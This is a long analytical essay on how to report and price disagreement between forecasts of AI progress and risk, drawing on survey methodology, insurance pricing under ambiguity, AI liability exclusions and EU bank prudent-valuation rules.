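The Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows how far people disagree, but not which models they use. For example, the most optimistic quarter of experts thought AI-discovered drugs would account for at least 50% of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter thought at most 10%. Profession doesn't explain such gaps. Only 32 of the institute's 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts were statistically significant, and about 20 would be expected by chance.

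The panelists' explanations give better clues. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's white paper on the first three surveys, participants wrote more than 460,000 words about their reasons. Someone would have to sort those reasons into models to compute a model spread.

### A share of experts is not a probability

The white paper also contained a mistake that shows how easily a report can misstate what a survey number means. The first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then asked what percentage of panelists would, at that time, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress.

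The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers on an online forum objected that respondents had to choose the closest of three scenarios, so even a real probability would have been the chance that "rapid" fitted best, not that everything in its description would come true. The institute quickly accepted this. Readers also objected that the institute had never asked for a probability. A footnote in the white paper added to the confusion by describing a third version of the question, about the probability that panelists would choose each scenario. In late 2025 the institute corrected the white paper and its online summary, which now give 23% as the expected share of panelists who would choose "rapid".

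Elections show the difference between a predicted vote share and a probability of winning. A candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote, with a standard error of three points, has about a 95% chance of winning.

The share of the panel choosing "rapid" could be higher or lower than the probability of rapid progress. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a probability p, and expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and a share b to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is p × a + (1 − p) × b, so three experts with very different views could all have answered 23%.

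| Chance of rapid progress (p) | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens (a) | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't (b) | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 90% | 20% | 23% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 33% | 60% | 5% | 23% |

The first section's formula for the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 is 2% + 8% × p. These three experts' values of p give risks of 2.3%, 3.8% and 4.6%. A user who treated the 23% as a probability would get 3.8%, without knowing that the other two figures were equally consistent with the answers.

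The institute chose its wording so that it could score the forecasts. In 2030 people may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger of the institute also argued that asking about the whole panel separates a stubborn expert's own view from a forecast of what other experts will conclude. These are good reasons to ask the question, but they don't justify reporting the answer as a probability. Karger called the effect on the white paper's results small, which is fair for a document with five main findings and 18 questions. The effect matters more to anyone who wants an arrival probability, because few of the other questions were about general AI progress.

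Rewording the report could not fix the data, because at least one panelist, an experienced forecaster, said afterwards that he had answered as if the question asked for a probability. Others may have done the same. A better survey would ask directly for the probability and then for the expected share, so that the institute could still score the second answer.

### A format for one forecast

Six entries are enough to avoid most of these problems. The table gives them for the Automated Coder, using the August 2026 forecasts. The AI Futures Project did not name a reference model, so the table uses the middle of the three forecasts.

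| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers. Forecast in August 2026, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. |
| Reference model | Halstead: 50% chance by January 2029 |
| Model set and admission rule | The project's three published forecasts of this event. The rule excludes forecasts of other events or under other conditions. All three forecasts rely on the same code. |
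| Each model's answer (10% to 90% dates) | Kokotajlo: November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030). Halstead: January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050). Lifland: January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070). |
| Model spread | 26 months between the earliest and latest medians |
| Assumption that explains most of the spread | The time horizon an AI needs to qualify. In April, changing it from one work-year to 125 accounted for 14 of the 18 months by which Lifland's parameters moved Kokotajlo's date. |

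The spread depends heavily on the admission rule. Including METR's 2032 forecast, which is for a roughly similar milestone, would raise the spread from 26 months to more than four years. A reader who thinks the two milestones are close enough can include it, because the rule is stated.

The last entry takes the most effort, since someone has to change the assumptions one at a time, but it is also the easiest for a policymaker to use. *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* warns that listing every possible uncertainty doesn't necessarily lead to informed decisions, and advises scientists to work out which ones matter for the decision.

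The date in the first entry matters too, because the project's November update has already made the later dates in this table obsolete.

### Cherry-picking and paralysis

A common objection to ranges is that each side will quote the end it likes. A company that opposes regulation could quote Lifland's 2070 date, and a campaigner could quote Kokotajlo's January 2027. Both dates are in the table, but each is an endpoint of one forecaster's range.

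Withholding the range wouldn't prevent this, since people can already choose among separately published forecasts. With the format, a critic can at least show which model a quoted figure came from and what the other models gave. The format is weaker against someone who chooses the models dishonestly. *Fostering trustworthy information* counts both strategically exaggerating uncertainty and concealing it as irresponsible. A forecaster who adds an absurd model to make the experts look hopelessly divided is exaggerating uncertainty, which is another reason to fix the admission rule first.

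A range also doesn't protect a forecast from politics. Benjamin and Budescu describe an official assessment in North Carolina that projected a 39-inch rise in sea level by 2100, with a range of 15 to 55 inches. Local groups that feared for the economy campaigned against the projection, and the government then banned policies based on it. The two researchers blame the projection's excessive precision, even though it included a range.

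A wide range can be a reason for officials to act, although the paralysis objection is that they will do nothing until it narrows. Most policymakers probably do prefer a single undisputed number. But in Northwestern University's *Earth Day 2026* (2026), Manski compares climate policy to buying insurance, which nobody would need if they could predict the future.

A government can choose a plan using only the range, with a rule that Manski and his colleagues apply to climate policy. For each model, the government calculates each plan's "regret", which is how much more that plan would cost than the best plan under that model. It then chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest. The table applies this rule to the government in the earlier example, where one camp gives an 80% chance of powerful AI by 2030 and the other gives 4%.

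| Plan | Regret if the 80% camp is right | Regret if the 4% camp is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full preparation | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| Partial preparation | 16 | 10 | 16 |
| No preparation | 44 | 0 | 44 |

The rule leads to partial preparation, as averaging with equal weights did, but it doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely each camp is to be right. Like Cont's range, it has the weakness that the most extreme models determine the result.

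Forecasters can still give a yes or no to officials who need one. According to the European Food Safety Authority's guidance, described in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, calling something "safe" implies some acceptable level of certainty. Once officials have set that level, scientists can answer without qualification. For instance, an AI regulator could decide to have its rules ready by the first year in which any admitted model gives a 50% chance of an Automated Coder. With the August forecasts, that would have been 2027.

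## When does the spread deserve a price?

Suppose an insurer is considering selling one policy that pays $100,000 if a particular event happens this year. One model gives the event a 1% chance, another gives it 5%, and the insurer finds them equally plausible. The expected loss is $3,000, the same as if both models gave 3%. As with the regulator's precaution, the gap between the models makes no difference to anyone who cares only about the expected result. Economists usually model insurers this way, as Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992) note in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*.

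Risk aversion doesn't justify putting a price on the spread. The policy pays either $100,000 or nothing, and under equal weights the chance of paying is 3% whether or not the models agree, so the gamble is the same. A single global AI catastrophe has the same structure because it either happens or doesn't.

The argument holds if there is only one event, the decision maker is content to act on an average, and the decision can't wait. Otherwise, the spread can be worth money.

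### Many policies, one probability

Suppose the insurer sells N of these policies, all with the same unknown probability p. Suppose also that claims are independent for any given p, so one customer's claim doesn't make another's more likely.

Let S be the number of claims. If the insurer knew p, the expected number would be Np and the variance Np(1 − p). Since it doesn't, it adds the average variance within the models to the variance between their expected claims, the same split that applied to arrival dates:

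Var(S) = E[Var(S | p)] + Var(E[S | p]) = N × E[p(1 − p)] + N² × Var(p)

For the two models, E[p(1 − p)] is the average of 0.01 × 0.99 and 0.05 × 0.95, which is 0.0287. Each probability lies 0.02 from the average, so Var(p) is 0.0004. With 1,000 policies, the variance of the number of claims is 28.7 + 400 = 428.7, and the standard deviation is about 20.7 claims. If the insurer knew that p was 3%, the variance would be 1,000 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 29.1 and the standard deviation about 5.4 claims.

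| Policies | Expected claims | Standard deviation if p is known to be 3% | Standard deviation if p is 1% or 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 5.4 | 20.7 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 17.1 | 200.7 |

The first row illustrates the objection, since the spread adds nothing when there is only one policy. The second term is larger than the first beyond about 72 policies. Insurers normally rely on selling many policies to make their results predictable. With a known probability, the standard deviation falls from 18% of expected claims at 1,000 policies to 6% at 10,000, but with two models it never falls below 67%.

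The insurer will probably see about 10 claims or about 50, and hardly ever the 30 it expects. If it charges $3,000 a policy, it will make or lose about $2 million. Suppose it adds a loading of half a standard deviation of total claims to the expected loss and divides it among its customers. The loading would be $270 a policy if p were known and $1,035 with the two models.

The insurer can reduce this exposure by selling different policies, but not by selling more of the same one. If it sold 100 policies in each of ten lines of business, each with its own pair of models and errors unrelated to those in the other lines, the standard deviation would be 8.3 claims instead of 20.7. The right loading for a spread therefore depends on what else the insurer has sold.

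Whether the spread deserves a price also depends on how much claims cluster. The table is still for 1,000 policies, but it accounts for clustering through the correlation between any two claims for a given p.

| Correlation between claims | Standard deviation if p is known to be 3% | Standard deviation if p is 1% or 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5.4 | 20.7 |
| 0.1 | 54.2 | 57.4 |
| 1 (one catastrophe triggers every claim) | 170.6 | 170.6 |

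If one catastrophe triggers all 1,000 claims, the position is again a single yes-or-no event, a thousand times larger. A risk-averse insurer should charge heavily for that danger, but not for disagreement between models. The spread matters most when losses are frequent and separate and nobody knows their common rate, as with errors by AI systems at thousands of unconnected firms.

### Aversion to ambiguity

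A person who refuses to put weights on the models, or dislikes relying on them, can't use the average. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the best-known rule for such a person, which economists call maxmin expected utility. Cont writes it as:

max over X of [ min over P of E_P[U(X)] ]

X is the action, P is a model, and U is the utility the decision maker gets from each result. The rule evaluates every action under the model that is worst for that action, then picks the action with the best worst case.

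Suppose the insurer with one policy doesn't mind ordinary risk but follows this rule. Its expected profit is the premium minus $1,000 under one model and the premium minus $5,000 under the other, so it will not sell for less than $5,000. If someone offered it a bet that pays $100,000 when the event happens, the worst case would be the 1% model, so the insurer would pay at most $1,000. The $4,000 gap between the two prices is Cont's range for this contract.

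A customer who faces the loss and follows the same rule would also value the cover at $5,000, so the insurer and customer can still trade. But customers may be less cautious than insurers. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1989) reports experiments in which professional actuaries and other economically sophisticated people were more averse to ambiguity when they set prices as a firm than as a consumer. If the customer will pay only $3,500, there is no sale.

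Like Cont's range, maxmin has the weakness that one implausible model can set the result. If the insurer admits a third model that gives 20%, the lowest premium rises to $20,000.

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a gentler rule in 2005, usually called the smooth model. It keeps the weights w_i and applies a second function, φ, to the expected utility under each model:

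value = Σ w_i × φ(E_i[U(X)])

If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary averaging. If φ curves downwards, a bad result under one model hurts more than an equally good result under another helps. Suppose φ(x) = −e^(−ax), where x is expected profit in thousands of dollars and a measures aversion to ambiguity. The lowest acceptable premium is (1/a) × ln(Σ w_i e^(aL_i)), where L_i is the expected loss under model i.

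| Aversion to ambiguity (a) | Lowest premium, equal weights | Lowest premium, 10% weight on the 5% model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain average) | $3,000 | $1,400 |
| 0.1 | $3,199 | $1,480 |
| 0.5 | $3,868 | $1,988 |
| 2 | $4,654 | $3,850 |
| Maxmin | $5,000 | $5,000 |

For small values of a, the loading is roughly a/2 times the between-model variance of the expected loss. With equal weights, that variance is 4 in squared thousands of dollars. An a of 0.1 therefore gives a loading of about $200, close to the $199 in the table. This approximation is the closest thing to a formula for the price of a model spread, but the price per policy rises with exposure. An insurer with the same aversion that sold ten such policies would need to charge about $4,325 for each.

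Nobody can measure a the way a statistician measures a loss rate, and a rival with no aversion to ambiguity could sell the policy at $3,000 and take the business. A loading based only on distaste for ambiguity should therefore be hard to keep in a competitive market. *Ambiguity and insurance*, a working paper from the London School of Economics, instead derives higher prices from an insurer's need to survive. The insurer maximises profit subject to a constraint that takes account of the whole range of estimates of its chance of ruin.

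### Waiting for evidence

If the insurer can find out which model is right before it commits, it can benefit from the spread by selling only if the lower estimate is correct. Suppose customers will pay only $2,500 for the $100,000 policy. The insurer would gain $1,500 a policy under the 1% model and lose $2,500 under the 5% model, an average loss of $500. If both models estimated 3%, it should never enter the market.

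With two models, the insurer can first sell 100 policies as a trial and count the claims. The chance of two claims or fewer is 92% under the 1% model and only 12% under the 5% model. If the insurer sells 10,000 more policies after two claims or fewer, and otherwise stops, its expected profit is $5.4 million, net of an expected $50,000 loss on the trial. At the average probability of 3%, each policy loses money on average, so all of this profit comes from the disagreement and the chance to test which model is right.

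Waiting for a study is less attractive when the loss may come before the answer. For the government preparing for powerful AI, a study that immediately settled the dispute between the 80% and 4% camps was worth up to 13 units of cost. If the study takes time, and a quarter of each camp's probability falls within the wait, when the government is unprotected, waiting is worth only 6.6 units. If half of each camp's probability falls within the wait, waiting is worth 0.2 units, so the government might as well act now.

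The value of waiting also depends on how good the new evidence will be. METR's November estimate moved several arrival dates within weeks, so waiting a few months can be informative about timing. Disagreement about harm has changed much less in response to evidence, so waiting does little to help anyone choose between the concerned group and the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 study.

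### What insurers charge

In surveys, insurance professionals charge more when experts disagree. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) summarises three of these surveys. Underwriters, who decide whether to offer cover and at what price, considered a storage tank with a 1% chance of a leak costing $1 million. They asked for $17,500 on average when the experts agreed on the probability and $27,000 when the experts disagreed widely. When the size of the loss was uncertain too, they asked for $32,300.

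Some actuaries wrote their reasoning on the questionnaire. For a 35% chance of losing $100,000, one quoted $35,000 when the probability was well established. When it was ambiguous, the actuary multiplied that by a "conf factor" of 1.25 and quoted $43,750. Kunreuther and colleagues warn that an underwriter who doesn't know about such a factor may add another. Two 25% loadings would raise the premium by 56%, charging the customer twice for the same disagreement.

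In the most revealing survey, actuaries priced a warranty on 100,000 computer components that each cost $100 to repair. The table gives their median answers for a 1% failure rate as a premium per component.

| How components fail | 1% is well established | 1% is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | $1.05 | $2.00 |
| All together or not at all | $1.22 | $11.11 |

The claims-variance argument predicts the opposite pattern. Ambiguity should raise the price when components fail independently, because the manufacturer has 100,000 exposures to one uncertain failure rate. When all the components fail together, there is only one event, so ambiguity should add nothing unless the actuary dislikes ambiguity itself. Yet when they all failed together, ambiguity raised the price ninefold, to a level that would be fair only if the failure rate were 11%. Hogarth and Kunreuther concluded that expected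 utility theory cannot explain those prices. Only 14 to 22 actuaries answered each version, but the difference is very large.

The underwriters' survey doesn't isolate ambiguity aversion as cleanly. The underwriters saw a best estimate of 1% and a sentence about wide disagreement, but no range. Some may have suspected that the true average was above 1%, in which case a higher premium would simply reflect a higher expected loss.

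Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, gave participants more precise information and separated vague experts from experts who contradict each other. They asked 80 American insurance professionals, mostly actuaries, to imagine insuring 1,000 homes, each with $100,000 at stake. Two modelling firms either both estimated a 1% yearly chance of serious damage, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, or disagreed, with one estimating 0.5% and the other 2%. The table gives the average yearly premium, using geometric means so that a few very high answers don't dominate.

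| Hazard | Both firms say 1% | Both say 0.5% to 2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

Premiums were 25% higher with vague forecasts than with agreed ones, and 30% higher with conflicting forecasts. The difference between vague and conflicting forecasts was not statistically significant overall, and it was reversed for fire. So there is only weak evidence that insurers charge more when forecasters conflict than when they share a vague forecast.

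Much of the increase may reflect a higher expected loss rather than a charge for ambiguity. The 1% in the agreed case is the geometric mean of 0.5% and 2%, but their ordinary average is 1.25%, which gives an expected loss of $1,250 instead of $1,000. Relative to the expected loss in each case, the insurers' mark-up was 28% when the firms agreed, 28% when they were vague and 33% when they conflicted.

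Cabantous and colleagues checked their result against the ordinary average and still found that insurers charged significantly more above the expected loss when the probability was ambiguous. But they subtracted an expected loss of $1,125 instead of the correct $1,250. Correcting this lowers the mean excess from $982 to $857 for vague forecasts and from $948 to $823 for conflicting ones, compared with $632 when forecasts agreed. The remaining gap is roughly $200, about three fifths of the published one.

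The mark-up rose most clearly for fire, from 14% to 29% when forecasts were vague. House fires mostly happen one at a time, so by the claims-variance argument a spread should cost most here. The researchers suggest another explanation, that insurers have plenty of data on fires and find an uncertain estimate suspicious. All 26 insurers who saw fire estimates that agreed thought the modelling firms competent, compared with 15 of the 25 who saw conflicting ones.

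The insurers also quoted premiums for a contract with its price fixed for 20 years. This contract should carry a larger loading for disagreement, because the insurer can't reprice as claims show which firm was right. But the average premiums were almost the same as for one year, at $1,582 with vague forecasts and $1,624 with conflicting ones. Insurers seem to charge something for ambiguity but not for losing the chance to reprice as they learn.

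### Pricing disagreement between climate models

Michael Barnett, William Brock and Lars Peter Hansen applied the theory of ambiguity aversion to climate change, where there is no market price to copy. They used it to calculate the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Models disagree about how much a ton warms the planet and how much the warming harms the economy. Their decision maker starts with weights on the models, then shifts them towards the models with worse outcomes, subject to a penalty that grows with the size of the shift. The social cost of carbon is the expected damage under the shifted weights, so disagreement raises it.

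The insurance example works the same way. With equal weights and an a of 0.5, the shifted weight on the 5% model is 88%. The expected loss under the shifted weights is $4,523, and subtracting the penalty of about $656 gives the $3,868 premium in the table. A small additional exposure to the same model error should cost the full $4,523 per policy, because the penalty isn't subtracted from a marginal price. The social cost of carbon is also a marginal price.

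The result still depends on the size of the penalty the economist chooses, just as the smooth model's result depends on a. But the choice is explicit, so a government that rejects it can recompute the carbon price with another value.

### How much to spend on AI risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates what a society should pay to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. American agencies value an average life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head. In the baseline, though, only half the risk can be removed, and spending a year's GDP on safety would remove half of that. The calculation assumes that the risk arrives once, at the end of ten years, and gives no weight to future generations.

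| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Risk of 0.1% | 0 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 1% (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk of 1%, but only a fifth is removable | 5.9% |
| Risk of 1%, but a year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |

Raising the risk from 0.1% to 2%, a range that published estimates easily exceed, raises optimal safety spending from nothing to almost a quarter of the economy. In the baseline, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes roughly 0.24%. Uncertainty about whether safety spending works matters about as much. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari (2023) stressed the huge uncertainty about the parameters but praised Jones for tackling an important problem despite the lack of data.

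Jones drew the uncertain parameters at random 10 million times and calculated the best level of spending for each draw. The average was 8.1% of GDP, and in a third of the draws the best level was zero. The average rose to 20.7% when the risk could be as high as 10% instead of 2%.

These averages are calculated as if the risk were known in each draw, but a government has to choose one budget before it knows the risk. Suppose it has two equally plausible models, one with a risk of 0.1% and the other with 1.9%, and keeps Jones's other baseline values. The best spending is zero under the first and about 22.6% under the second, which averages 11.3%. But extinction is a single yes-or-no event, so the expected-value objection applies, and the government should spend 15.8%, the best level for the average risk of 1%.

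Someone who accepts Jones's framework and the equal weights should therefore spend 15.8% of GDP whether or not the models agree. A government that followed maxmin would spend 22.6%, because the 1.9% model gives the worse outcome at any level of spending. The extra 6.8% of GDP a year is a price for the spread alone, and only aversion to ambiguity justifies it. A citizen who doesn't share that aversion could reasonably object to paying it. The stronger reason to spend heavily is the 1.9% model's effect on the average, which matters even without aversion to ambiguity.

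### AI cover in late 2026

Many commercial insurers have declined to set a price for ordinary AI losses, such as injuries, defamation and faulty products. Until recently most policies didn't mention AI, so they covered these losses by default. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms on which most American general liability policies build, introduced optional clauses that exclude losses "arising out of" generative AI (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

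*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three AI exclusion clauses. One excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third excludes bodily injury and property damage under coverage for products and completed work. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the clauses. She expected insurers to adopt them, but said it would not be clear how widely until policies came up for renewal.

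*Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies by November. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding it, and that most companies have not bought AI-specific cover. Her company aims to give insurers evidence for pricing AI, so she has a commercial interest in this gap in cover, but the trade press broadly agrees with her about exclusions. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are adding wording that explicitly covers AI, while American insurers concentrate on exclusions.

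Lyons attributes the exclusions to AI's ability to turn one error into thousands of claims and to insurers' lack of loss history. His example is a badly calibrated vision system on a production line that could pass an entire run of defective goods before anyone noticed. The short loss history creates a spread between plausible loss rates, which a loading could cover. The simultaneous claims are the clustering problem, which would remain even if every model agreed on the rate.

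The interviews by Kunreuther and colleagues suggest why some insurers refuse a risk instead of charging more. Reinsurers, who insure other insurers, said they would probably cover a risk at a higher price if experts disagreed about its probability or if it was merely unfamiliar. They tended to refuse at any price if they suspected they lacked important information. AI partly fits this last case, because a developer usually knows far more about its system's failures than an insurer does.

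About 20 years ago, insurers found that their standard policies were covering hacking losses nobody had priced, so they excluded those losses and then sold separate cyber policies. Lyons sees the same pattern happening faster with AI. If separate AI policies become common, their premiums will combine the expected loss, a loading for simultaneous claims and a loading for disagreement about the rate. Buyers will see only the total unless insurers publish the parts.

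## What would it mean to hold a reserve against model disagreement?

The holder of a reserve can release it once the evidence arrives, unlike an insurer that charges a loading. European law already requires banks to hold a reserve against disagreement between pricing models.

### The European rule for banks

A bank records its derivatives at fair value, the price at which it could expect to sell them. Article 11 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/101* (2016) sets out how the bank should allow for model uncertainty when nobody quotes a price. The bank values the contract under a range of alternative models and calibrations, then picks a price within the resulting range that it is 90% confident it could get or better. It deducts the difference between fair value and this lower "prudent value" from its capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs its losses.

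Suppose a bank's own model values a contract at €10 million, and other dealers' models give values from €7.5 million to €11 million. The bank is 90% confident that it could sell for at least €8.4 million, so the adjustment is €1.6 million. If its accounts already subtract €0.5 million for the same uncertainty, it deducts only the remaining €1.1 million. Under the simpler of the two permitted formulas, the bank then halves the sum of its adjustments, because many small valuation errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction.

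The deduction is smaller than Cont's range because it covers only the side on which the bank would lose money and doesn't extend to the worst model. But choosing a 90% point requires judging how plausible each value is, which calculating Cont's range doesn't require.

When the bank cannot build a range for a contract, it uses expert judgment instead. The experts must consider how complex the product is, how many mathematical approaches could apply, whether most of the market wants the same side of the trade, which risks nobody can hedge, and how well the model captures the payoff. Once a year, the bank also applies the expert method to a sample of models that do have a range and compares the two results. This check is worth copying in other fields because it tests expert judgment against a range built without it.

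If none of the regular methods works, the bank uses a crude formula. For a derivative, it deducts from its capital all the profit it has recorded on the contract, plus 10% of the notional value, the nominal amount on which payments depend. If the notional value is €50 million and the recorded profit is €2 million, the bank deducts €7 million. A deduction that large gives the bank a strong reason to find alternative models.

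### The stalled amendments

In January 2024, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for EU banks, proposed changes to its prudent valuation standards, partly to reduce the variation between banks' adjustments (EBA, 2024). The changes would apply the crude formula to more contracts and let banks halve their adjustments only if their accounts already allowed for the same uncertainty. EBA's *Consultation on Regulatory Technical Standards on prudent valuation* (2024) lists 14 responses, half of them from associations of banks.

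The most detailed published objections come from the Association for Financial Markets in Europe, a lobby group for large banks. AFME's *Consultation Response RTS on Prudent Valuation* (2024) argues that the changes exceed the EBA's mandate and would push deductions "far beyond a 90% confidence level". It also objects to the use of notional value. A derivative with a notional value of €10 and a payoff multiplier of one million pays the same as an ordinary one with a notional value of €10 million, but 10% of the notional value is €1 for the first and €1 million for the second. Finance Sweden, the Swedish banks' association, calls a charge based on notional value "a very crude measure". The *Response to consultation on Regulatory Technical Standards on prudent valuation* from ABI, the Italian banks' association, complains of "excessive conservatism". Banks gain from smaller deductions, so their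 view of the right total deserves some suspicion, but the arithmetic about notional values is correct.

AFME also objected to a proposal to trust pooled price estimates only when at least ten firms contribute to them. A data service with nine contributors would then look hard for a tenth, even a poorly informed one, which might make the estimate worse. A regulator who required a minimum number of AI forecasting models would create the same incentive.

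AFME holds that fair value in the accounts should be a neutral best estimate, and that building caution into it would mislead readers. Caution belongs in the capital deduction, where everyone can see its size. Separating the best estimate from the caution would also help with AI forecasts, since a reader who sees a date of 2032 cannot tell whether the forecaster has moved it to be safe.

The proposals seem to have stalled. The list of policy work for 2026 in EBA (2025) has no item on prudent valuation. In October 2025 the Commission postponed 115 "non-essential" financial rules until at least October 2027, but the summary in *Commission letter on de-prioritisation of financial services level 2*, by the law firm CMS, does not list the prudent valuation rule among them. The 2016 text, last amended in 2020, therefore appears to still be in force.

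In the United States, by contrast, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance in 2011 that asked banks to have independent staff challenge their models, and to validate the models before and during use. Banks could allow for uncertainty by adjusting a model's output cautiously or by using other models beside it. The guidance set no 90% point and no formula for a deduction. The agencies also warned that caution can become an excuse for not improving a model, and the European deduction does little to prevent this.

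### Money

Reserves of money suit losses that are frequent and separate. An insurer with 1,000 policies of $100,000 each has two equally plausible models, which give claim rates of 1% and 5%. If it charges the expected loss, it collects $3 million in premiums. If it knew the rate was 3%, it could be 90% confident of at most 37 claims, and would need $0.7 million beyond its premiums. With the two models, the same confidence requires enough for 56 claims, or $2.6 million beyond its premiums. The disagreement accounts for $1.9 million of the reserve. If claims come in near 10, as the 1% model predicts, the insurer can release the money.

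The 90% standard fails for a single rare loss. If a $1 billion loss has a 1% chance under one model and a 10% chance under the other, the average chance of no loss is 94.5%, so the banks' rule would set the reserve at zero. The regulator could instead require a bond, which is money that a developer hands over and gets back if no harm occurs. A bond equal to the expected loss under the pessimistic model would be $100 million, a tenth of the damage. A $1 billion bond would cover all of it, but if tying up money costs 5% a year, the developer would pay $50 million a year, nearly as much as the average expected loss of $55 million.

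A shared fund is cheaper than separate reserves. Suppose ten developers each face this risk every year, and their losses are independent under either model. A fund that can pay for one loss runs short in 13% of years, and one that can pay for two runs short in 3.5%. For the larger fund, each developer would contribute $200 million instead of holding $1 billion alone. However, a flaw in a component that all ten use could cause ten losses at once, and the fund would cover only two of them.

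No fund can cover the largest risks. American agencies value an average life at $10 million, so a catastrophe that killed 800 million people would cost $8,000 trillion, many times what the world produces in a year, and an extinction would leave nobody to compensate. For such risks, a bond might help only by making developers more careful, and a developer that would be bankrupt anyway has little reason to care how large the bond is. A reserve against these outcomes therefore has to be extra time or a margin of probability, rather than money.

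### Time

Suppose five models put the 50% date for some dangerous AI capability at the start of 2029, 2030, 2032, 2037 and 2049, and a regulator uses the model that gives 2032 as its reference. If the regulator finishes its rules by 2029, it holds a reserve of three years. To follow the banks more closely, it would have to find the date by which there is only a 10% chance that the capability has arrived. The table shows five attempts to find that date, with waiting times counted from the start of 2027.

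| How the regulator finds the early date | Date | Years held back |
|---|---|---|
| The earliest of the five dates | January 2029 | 3.0 |
| The 10% point, interpolated between the two earliest dates | May 2029 | 2.6 |
| The 10% point of a normal curve fitted to the dates | November 2024 | 7.1 |
| The 10% point of a normal curve fitted to the logarithms of the waiting times | September 2028 | 3.3 |
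| The 10% point of an equally weighted pool, if each model's 10% to 90% range runs from half to twice its median waiting time | August 2028 | 3.4 |

The normal curve gives an early date that has already passed. That date depends on the 2049 model, which stretches the curve in both directions. If that model gave 2069 instead, the early date would move back to 2017, so a more sceptical model would make the regulator more alarmed about early arrival.

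The other rows agree to within a year, but that is not very reassuring. The first four treat each model as a single date and ignore its range, so they give the 10% point among models. Only the last gives the date by which there is a 10% chance of arrival. Five models are also too few to locate a 10% point. If they were random draws from all the models that competent people might build, a sixth model would have a one-in-six chance of giving an earlier date than any of them. With nine models, the chance that the next one would be earlier than all the others would fall to one in ten. There would also be a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) that none of the five was in the earliest tenth of possible models. Real forecasting models share data and assumptions, so five of them provide less information than five random draws.

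The banks' rule for such cases is expert judgment with a yearly check. Forecasters could similarly use their judgment and check it on questions that many models answer and that resolve soon, such as what the longest time horizon will be at the end of the year. This check would be weaker than the banks', because accuracy on short-run questions may not carry over to long-run ones.

Whoever chooses the models controls the reserve. If an AI company keeps the list and excludes the models that give 2029 and 2030 because it considers them too speculative, the earliest date becomes 2032 and the three-year reserve disappears. Article 11 limits this by referring to models that market participants use, not only the bank's own. That protection is partial, because models in wide use can agree and still be wrong, as the standard risk models did until 2008. For AI, a body that the reserve doesn't constrain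 should keep the list and publish what it leaves out.

Planning for the early end of the range can do harm if AI arrives late. Sarma and colleagues write that if powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the harm will be vivid and easy to blame on someone, while if it arrives in 2050, early preparation will look like a modest investment in expertise. But they also note that premature regulation can favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back open-source work and weaken defensive uses of AI, and that nobody can count the innovations people never attempted. They add that the argument from catastrophe can justify almost any amount of spending.

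A regulator can decide how early to be ready by comparing the cost of readiness with the damage it would prevent. Suppose staying ready costs 4 units a year, and arrival in a year without readiness does 100 units of avoidable damage. A year of readiness is worth its cost if the chance of arrival in that year exceeds 4%. In the pool from the last row of the table, the chance is about 2.5% for 2027 and 13% for 2028. The regulator should therefore be ready from the start of 2028, four years before its reference date. If readiness cost 20 units a year, no year in the pool would justify it. The 90% standard is a convention, and a regulator that can estimate these costs doesn't need it.

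Some preparations cost so little that the decision to make them is easy. Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with measures that are useful whether powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, or by an unexpected technical route. Their examples for governments are technical expertise, the capacity to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking progress, and forums for international coordination.

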